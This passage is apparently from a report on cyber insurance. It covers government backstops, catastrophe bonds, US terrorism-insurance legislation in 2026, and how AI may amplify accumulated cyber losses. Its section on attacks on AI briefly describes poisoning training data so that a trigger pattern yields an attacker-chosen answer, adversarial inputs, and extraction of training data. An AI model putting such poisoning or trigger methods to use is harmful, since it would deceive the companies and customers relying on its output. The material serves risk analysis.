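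A pool gives the government some protection from the start and lets the price reflect risk before a loss. The US terrorism programme collects its surcharge only after a loss, too late to influence how much risk an insurer took on. But a new cyber pool would be small for years. If it received a tenth of the world's 2025 cyber premiums, or about USD 1.6 billion a year, it would need about five years to accumulate USD 8.1 billion, Lloyd's 2017 estimate of the average insured loss from an extreme cloud attack. Until then, the government guarantee would provide most of the protection. If the industry had to repay the government in full, the guarantee would resemble a large emergency loan more than a subsidy, but taxpayers would still bear the risk that the industry could not repay it.

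Until 2024, Pool Re set the rules for underwriting terrorism risk. It is now moving to contracts that cover an insurer's whole portfolio and give the insurer more freedom to set each customer's price. BENS favours this model for cyber insurance because a company with good security could pay less. BENS also wants to eventually merge the federal terrorism, flood and cyber schemes into one pool, reasoning that unrelated disasters seldom deplete the same fund at the same time.

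BENS and FDD disagree about which losses a backstop should cover. FDD would concentrate on risks that cyber policies already cover. BENS would have its pool pay for attacks that policies now exclude as war, including the income companies lose while their operations are shut down.

Whether a backstop supports existing cover or covers excluded attacks matters more than how it is financed. Supporting existing cover mainly protects insurers' capital, and it narrows the protection gap only if insurers then sell more cover or charge less for it. Customers would gain protection they lack today from a backstop for excluded attacks, but the government would bear the losses insurers least want. Swiss Re Institute's 2022 example, threats to critical infrastructure, is closer to the BENS approach.

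### Selling the risk to investors

Both Swiss Re studies also discuss insurance-linked securities as a private alternative. In 2017 Swiss Re thought new securities might eventually let capital market investors take on certain cyber risks, and in 2022 the Institute suggested developing a market for such securities.

The best-known type is the catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate company that holds it as collateral, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay later. They earn interest, which comes partly from the insurer's payments for the protection. If a specified catastrophe occurs, the insurer takes some or all of the collateral. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

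Cyber insurers have reason to look for new capital. They pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10–15% in property and liability insurance, and ten reinsurers reportedly provide more than 80% of the reinsurance capacity. In *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, a study for the Geneva Association, Pain (2024) found that the capital shortage was not yet holding the market back but expected further growth to require outside capital.

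At least five insurers and reinsurers issued cyber securities between the start of 2023 and December 2024. By then cyber catastrophe bonds totalled USD 800 million, less than 1.7% of all catastrophe bonds and about a tenth of the Lloyd's figure for an extreme cloud attack. Investors demanded higher returns for cyber risk than for natural disaster risk. Pain described the market as still developing rather than about to grow rapidly.

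One difficulty is basis risk, the chance that a bond's payout does not match the insurer's loss. For example, a bond might pay an insurer USD 100 million if a single attack costs the industry more than USD 5 billion. If an attack costs the industry USD 4 billion, the bond pays nothing, even if the insurer loses USD 300 million because many of its customers relied on a provider that failed in the attack.

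A bond tied to the insurer's own claims avoids most of this problem, but investors must then trust how the insurer chooses customers and handles claims. Differences in policy wording make that harder. Pain recommends simpler wording and reinsurance for specifically defined scenarios. A bond that covers only a cloud outage would be easier for investors to assess, though it would leave the insurer exposed to losses from a worm.

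Investors also worry that a cyberattack would hurt their other assets. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on most of the shares in a pension fund. A cyberattack that stopped cloud services or payments could hurt thousands of companies at once, so an investor might lose a cyber bond's collateral just as share prices fell. Pain's 2023 report cites a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy USD 3.5 trillion. Investors who fear such an event will ask for extra interest or not buy the bonds.

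A government would lose tax revenue in the same crisis, but its advantage is that it can usually borrow and spread the cost over many years. Securities are therefore more likely to add a layer of cover below a government backstop than to replace it.

### Objections

von Herberstein (2024), in *A Government Cybersecurity Backstop Isn’t a Silver Bullet*, argues that a badly designed scheme would let insurers unload complex risks onto taxpayers and relieve the pressure on companies to adopt basic security. Edouard von Herberstein runs SPECTRA, a cyber insurance platform, and so has an interest in a private market. BENS answers the security concern by making the US government's voluntary cybersecurity framework a minimum standard for access to the backstop.

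That condition would help with the customers, but they are probably the smaller part of the problem. A company with untested backups would still suffer from ordinary ransomware, even if the government helped cover catastrophic losses. A backstop changes an insurer's incentives more. Once a specialist insurer in the earlier example has used up its deductible, it bears only 20 cents of each further dollar of claims, so it has less reason to turn away another customer who depends on the same cloud provider. A security standard for customers wouldn't change that, but a pool could charge insurers more as their exposure to a single provider grew.

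Von Herberstein's stronger argument is that insurers have less need to learn about their customers' risks if the government takes the worst losses. Insurers rely on yes-or-no questionnaires that nobody verifies, and often don't know which technology their customers use or where their data centres are. He wants security companies and insurers to share such data before anyone sets the size of a backstop. He points to natural catastrophes, where heavy losses around 1990 led to narrow public schemes, and better data later helped attract more than USD 100 billion of private risk capital.

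Critics also fear that public money will crowd out private cover. Pain acknowledges the worry but replies that taxpayers would probably have to bear much of the cost of a cyber catastrophe anyway, and that the terms are better agreed beforehand. This is persuasive for attacks that stop hospitals or power grids, since few governments would refuse to help, but weaker for a costly cloud outage that mainly reduces company profits.

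The terrorism programme provides evidence for both sides. A 2015 law cut the government's share of losses from 85% to 80% and raised the trigger from USD 100 million to USD 200 million, so insurers now carry more of the risk. But Congress meant the programme to last three years and has extended it four times. The Congressional Research Service sees little apparent success in developing a longer-term private solution. This may be because the backstop displaced private cover, or because private insurers could never have carried the risk alone.

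Insurers also object that a government may press them to cover everything in return for its support, just as the terrorism law obliges them to offer terrorism insurance. Under a similar duty for cyber, insurers would have to pay deductibles and a share of further losses on risks they consider uninsurable.

The insurer Zurich and the broker Marsh McLennan, which both profit from a larger cyber market, addressed this boundary in Marsh McLennan's *Closing the cyber risk protection gap*. According to EC MEA's *Marsh McLennan and Zurich urge public private action*, they consider mass malware and a mass cloud outage insurable up to a certain level of loss, and the failure of critical infrastructure generally uninsurable. A backstop could use the same distinction, sharing the upper part of malware and cloud losses while the government covered almost all losses from infrastructure failures. Von Herberstein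 also accepts that a backstop can be useful where private insurers will not take part, if the boundary is clear.

Drawing the boundary also requires defining a catastrophe. Verisk calls an event a catastrophe once insured losses pass USD 250 million, but NotPetya cost insurers more than ten times that without threatening the industry's survival. BENS would require the government to establish only that an attack was large enough, not who carried it out. Disputes about size would remain, because claims can take months to emerge.

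The delay would matter most to insurers, because under the terrorism model they must pay customers before the Treasury reimburses them. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of a suspected terrorist attack that it was considering certification, and to decide within 90 days of that announcement, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

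### US government action in 2026

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the US cybersecurity agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks warrant a federal insurance response. The two agencies asked for public comments that September. BENS reports that the overwhelming majority of industry respondents supported the general idea of a backstop but disagreed about its design. Their support is weak evidence that a backstop would benefit the public, since insurers and security companies would be among the main beneficiaries.

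The U.S. Treasury raised the subject again in March 2026, in a review of the terrorism insurance programme. It asked whether changes to the types of insurance covered, the deductibles or the federal share would encourage companies to buy cover against cyberterrorism, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's Annual Checkup on Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The Treasury's June report lists monitoring of the cyber market as ongoing work and models three cyber events: ransomware attacks on an email provider and on an operating system, and the mass withdrawal of the digital certificates that computers use to verify one another.

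Congress has moved faster on the federal terrorism insurance backstop, which expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

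Rosanes (2026) noted in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the two bills differ on key thresholds. At the end of September, the chambers still had to agree on one text. Neither bill would create a separate cyber programme, based on the Congressional Research Service's description of them in June. Recamara (2026) reported in *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* that Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal but called cyber unfinished business.

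## AI as an amplifier of attacks and accumulated losses

AI could change how often cyberattacks succeed and how many policyholders each one hits, and therefore how much a backstop would have to cover. Swiss Re had already discussed AI briefly in its 2017 sigma study. It wrote in the Spanish edition that computers running AI algorithms could search millions of lines of code for weaknesses to exploit, and that researchers had shown how to steal and manipulate machine-learning models. It also cited a survey by the professional association ISACA and the security company RSA, in which 62% of respondents expected the spread of AI to increase cyber risk.

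At the time, Swiss Re was more worried about the cloud. In 2017 SONAR, its annual report on emerging risks, ranked the build-up of cloud risk among the biggest short-term challenges and placed AI legislation further in the future, according to Insurance Journal (2017). In a discussion of ransomware in November 2022, Swiss Re Institute noted that AI was improving both attack and defence, citing a 2019 Deloitte article. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, and Swiss Re wrote much more about AI from 2023 onwards.

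### AI systems as targets

Swiss Re's *AI getting hacked*, part of the 2023 SONAR report, describes several attacks on AI itself. An attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training data, so that a certain pattern triggers an answer the attacker chose, such as an exceptionally high credit score. An attacker can also mislead an intact model with a specially designed input, such as a sticker on a car that might make an automated claims tool misjudge the damage. A third method is to send a model many carefully designed queries to extract confidential records from its training data. Swiss Re cites a 2018 case in which two people in China tricked the facial recognition in a government tax system and stole USD 77 million.

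Poisoning has the clearest link to accumulated losses. Many companies build tools on a model that someone else trained, and a hidden flaw in that model could pass into all of those tools. Swiss Re mentions pre-trained models as a route for attacks but doesn't trace how the losses might spread across an insurer's customers. It does say that claims could fall on professional liability, casualty and health policies as well as cyber. According to *New Vulnerabilities Accompany Growing Reliance on AI, Machine Learning* (2023), AI hacking was one of only two themes that Swiss Re rated as having a high potential impact that year.

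Swiss Re Institute's *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024) compares AI risk across ten industries. One of its six risk categories is cyber, which covers weaknesses in AI systems and malicious use of them. The Institute estimated the probability of incidents from past records, and used patent applications to judge where the risk would lie in eight to ten years. It estimated severity from historical losses, then put both measures on a common scale and averaged them. IT services ranked as the riskiest industry for 2024–2025, and health and pharmaceuticals for 2032–2034.

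An insurer can't convert these rankings into a loss estimate. The severity scores also depend on how much US insurers lost on each kind of damage in 2022, which probably understates losses from cyber incidents because most victims were uninsured.

The study also discusses AI that writes software. GitHub reported that more than half of the programmers on its platform used AI to develop code in 2023. Laboratory research found that AI tools produced insecure code, and that people were less likely to question it. Companies that use the same tool may therefore have similar flaws in their software. The Institute warned that AI risks could "accumulate unseen within insurers' portfolios", but did not estimate how much.

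### Dependence on a few providers

Swiss Re Institute returned to the subject in January 2026 with *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape*, by the economist Mahir Rasheed. The study is part of the sigma insights series, which is separate from sigma, and much of it concerns the economy. Its most prominent estimate is that a lasting 20% fall in the valuation of AI-heavy US shares could wipe out at least USD 10 trillion of household wealth.

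The study also analysed 187 examples of insurers using AI and found that fewer than 5% of the insurers had disclosed any financial effect. Press accounts differ on the 187, which Global Reinsurance describes as reported use cases and Asia Insurance Post as a sample of major insurers. *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand* (Gallin, 2026) quotes the study at length, and the study's phrase "analysis of insurance use cases" favours the first reading. Both readings concern insurers' own use of AI, so the figure has no bearing on how much cyber loss AI might cause.

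The part on cyber risk is brief but more specific than the Institute's earlier work. Rasheed argues that AI can strengthen existing threats through deepfakes, data manipulation and fraud, and that reliance on a few large cloud and AI providers concentrates risk. An outage at one of them could spread through supply chains and cause losses on many policies.

Those losses may also fall under several types of policy at once. Suppose a bank's AI adviser fails because of a fault at the company that supplies the model. The bank loses income while the service is down, customers sue over bad advice they received before anyone noticed, and shareholders sue the directors for relying on the adviser. That one fault leads to claims under business interruption, professional liability and directors' liability cover. An insurer that totals its exposure separately for each type of policy could miss the connection.

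### The September 2026 report

In *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, Swiss Re's cyber reinsurance team (not the Institute) argues that AI appears mainly to amplify known cyber risks rather than create entirely new categories of insured loss. Attackers can use AI to find flaws faster, automate attacks and write more convincing phishing messages, while defenders can use it to detect intrusions and respond automatically. Fabian Willi, who heads Swiss Re's key cyber accounts, said AI-related claims "remain limited today", according to Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026).

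Swiss Re sets out six AI-driven incident scenarios and says that typical commercial cyber policies may already cover a subset of such incidents, because an AI model can fall within a policy's definition of a computer system. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) overstates this claim by changing "a subset" to "many".

The definition could decide whether a customer gets paid. For example, a retailer's policy might cover income lost after an attack on its computer system. If hackers corrupt the AI model that orders its stock, the retailer has a good argument for a claim if the model counts as part of that system. If an outside company runs the model, the retailer may need cover for interruptions at its suppliers. Currat and colleagues found that such cover is not standard and often applies only to named suppliers or certain kinds of provider. If nobody attacked the model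 and it ordered the wrong goods, the loss may not be a cyber claim at all.

Currat and colleagues use the term "silent AI" for policies that neither include nor exclude AI-related losses, by analogy with silent cyber. They report that most cyber policies do not yet exclude AI risks. They quote Munich Re, which considers the AI risks that cyber policies now cover "manageable" and sees no need for broad exclusions at this stage. But Munich Re notes that policies often don't mention risks such as poisoned data or false model output.

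Swiss Re's thesis concerns only the categories of loss, such as ransom payments and lost income, and would still be true if AI made each of them ten times as common. The small number of AI-related claims is weak evidence about AI's role in attacks, because a ransomware victim may never learn whether the criminals used AI to break in. Swiss Re also has a commercial reason to prefer this view, since insurers can keep selling existing policies if AI losses fit within them.

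### Two routes to accumulated loss

AI could cause losses on many policies at once in two main ways. It could help attackers find and exploit flaws in software that thousands of companies use, or an AI provider that those companies depend on could fail or be attacked.

When many customers use the same software, how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw matters more than whether their attack is new. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and 4,000 of them use the same program. The software's maker announces a flaw and releases a patch, and every ten days half of the customers who still need the patch install it. If attackers take 30 days to build a working attack, 500 customers are still vulnerable when it begins. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 3,700 customers are still vulnerable.

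The flaw and the kind of loss are the same in both cases, but the faster attack can reach more than seven times as many policyholders. To keep that number at 500, customers would have to patch 30 times as fast, with half of those still unpatched installing the patch every eight hours. If attackers find the flaw before the maker does, no patch exists and all 4,000 policyholders are vulnerable. These numbers are illustrative.

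The loss from a provider's failure depends on how well its customers can work without it. A law firm that uses AI to summarise documents can go back to reading them, but a retailer whose AI agents process every order may have to stop selling. A compromise could be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice, and a poisoned model might give bad answers for months.

Cloud computing shows how concentrated such dependence can become. Currat and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that each had a significant outage in 2025. They count AI providers among the services that many firms share. Cloud and AI dependence can also overlap. Swiss Re's September 2026 report cites a Microsoft outage that affected both ChatGPT's internet search and Microsoft's Copilot. An insurer that listed its customers' cloud and AI providers separately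 might treat one such failure as two unrelated risks.

Swiss Re's publications differ in which route they cover:

| Publication | Shared software | AI providers | Estimate of accumulated loss from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigma study, 2017 | AI searches code for flaws | Not covered in its passage on AI | None |
| SONAR, 2023 | Not covered | Tampered pre-trained models | None |
| *Tech-tonic shifts*, 2024 | Insecure code written by AI | General warning about unseen accumulation | Relative risk scores only |
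| sigma insights, January 2026 | General increase in cyber threats | Reliance on a few cloud and AI providers | None in the Institute's summary |
| Reinsurance team's report, September 2026 | Faster discovery of flaws and automated attacks | General growth in digital dependence | None |

The closest figure is for buildings and equipment. *Insuring AI*, a March 2026 study by the Institute, notes that a single AI data centre now costs up to USD 20 billion. That figure helps a property insurer judge its exposure to a fire or storm at one site, but it does not include the income that the data centre's customers would lose. Lloyd's 2017 cloud scenario, with an average economic loss of USD 53 billion in its extreme version, remains a better starting point for estimating losses from a provider failure, although it predates the widespread use of AI services.

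### Evidence from 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up attacks comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous to release to the public. According to Currat and colleagues, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working attacks 181 times with no human help after the initial instruction, while Anthropic's previous leading model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

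These results show what attackers could do with such a model rather than what they have done. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the model to find and fix 271 flaws. But in June, Currat and colleagues reported that 99% of the flaws Anthropic itself had found were still unpatched. They warned that if attackers used a future model to exploit such flaws in widely used software, thousands of insured organisations could suffer losses at once.

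Data on actual attacks also show an increase. Currat and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025, and Beazley Security, which saw active exploitation rise by 43% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter. Beazley Security also highlighted a large AI-assisted supply-chain attack whose victims included the European Commission. Both companies sell protection, so they gain if customers are worried.

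Insured losses need not rise at the same rate as exploitation, since a single flaw in a common email server can do more damage than a hundred in obscure programs. The number of newly found flaws is an even weaker guide to losses. Beazley Security noted that people were using AI tools to find a growing number of the flaws they report to companies for a reward, but if those flaws are mostly trivial, attackers will exploit a smaller share of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that more than 80% of phishing emails in late 2024 and early 2025 involved AI, but that figure doesn't measure how often people fall for them.

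In the main markets, Currat and colleagues found that cyber insurance claims were becoming less frequent or levelling off in some segments, mainly because insured firms had better defences, while the average claim from large companies had grown. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Europe for mid-size and large firms, whose claims frequency reached a five-year low. Small and medium firms, however, had sharp increases in both the number and the cost of claims.

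This pattern fits Swiss Re's view that AI amplifies familiar risks, with large firms so far able to keep up and smaller ones falling behind. But it can't show that AI has little effect. Chubb's US figures, which Currat and colleagues reproduce, end in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Claims data also cover only insured firms, and insurers choose customers partly for their security, so the small firms that are easiest to attack are the least likely to appear in the data.

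Outside Swiss Re, the main disagreement is about how much of AI risk is new. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* concludes that much of it is "fundamentally new" and proposes a separate framework. CyberCube sells cyber risk models, so it would benefit if insurers agreed. But the paper also describes cases where AI expands "business as usual" for cyber risk, and cyber and crime policies generally still cover the losses. Its broader conclusion also applies to other kinds of insurance, so it conflicts with Swiss Re less than the wording suggests.

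Chubb takes a position between the two in its guide to AI risk. It calls AI "a risk multiplier, not a standalone peril", yet says the way losses arise is fundamentally changing, partly because of speed, scale and dependency. S&P Global expects in *Soft Market, Hard Reality* that AI and geopolitical tension will keep pushing up underlying claims. Currat and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the new models.

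### When past losses mislead

Currat and colleagues name AI among the developments that could quickly make old loss data too dated for pricing. This could happen even if Swiss Re is right that AI mostly amplifies known risks.

If the number of claims grew by 20% a year and an insurer based its 2027 price on its average for 2022–2026, it would receive about 67% more claims than it had priced for, all of a familiar kind. Actuaries normally avoid this mistake by projecting the trend forward. But if claims from large firms have been flat or falling, that projection would keep the price low just as attackers gained better tools.

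Most business policies renew every year, so insurers can correct errors in ordinary claims fairly quickly, as they did after the ransomware surge of 2020. Errors about shared events are much harder to correct. In the middle case of the earlier example, with 1,000 policies of USD 10 million each, there was a 0.1% chance each year that every policy would pay out.

If AI tripled the yearly probability of the shared event from 0.1% to 0.3%, the average yearly loss would rise from USD 100 million to USD 120 million, so the insurer should charge about a fifth more. The insurer would find almost no reason in its records to do so, since there would still be a 94% chance of twenty years without the event. The 1-in-100 loss would also stay at about USD 170 million. If the probability then rose above 1%, the 1-in-100 loss would jump to USD 10 billion, even though the type of loss was the same.

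AI could also push the probability down. If software makers find their own flaws first, attackers have fewer to exploit, and Currat and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will cut the cost of a security test from USD 20,000–120,000 to almost nothing. That would help small firms most, if they had the staff to fix what the tests found. An insurer might be right to lower its prices if its customers patched faster than attackers could build new attacks.

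Swiss Re advises insurers to monitor exposures and loss trends and to make sure prices reflect the risk. Insurers should be able to see AI's effect on ordinary claims in loss trends within a few years. For events that hit many customers at once, they would learn more from how quickly customers install patches and which AI providers those customers rely on. Insurers can collect that information before anyone files a claim.
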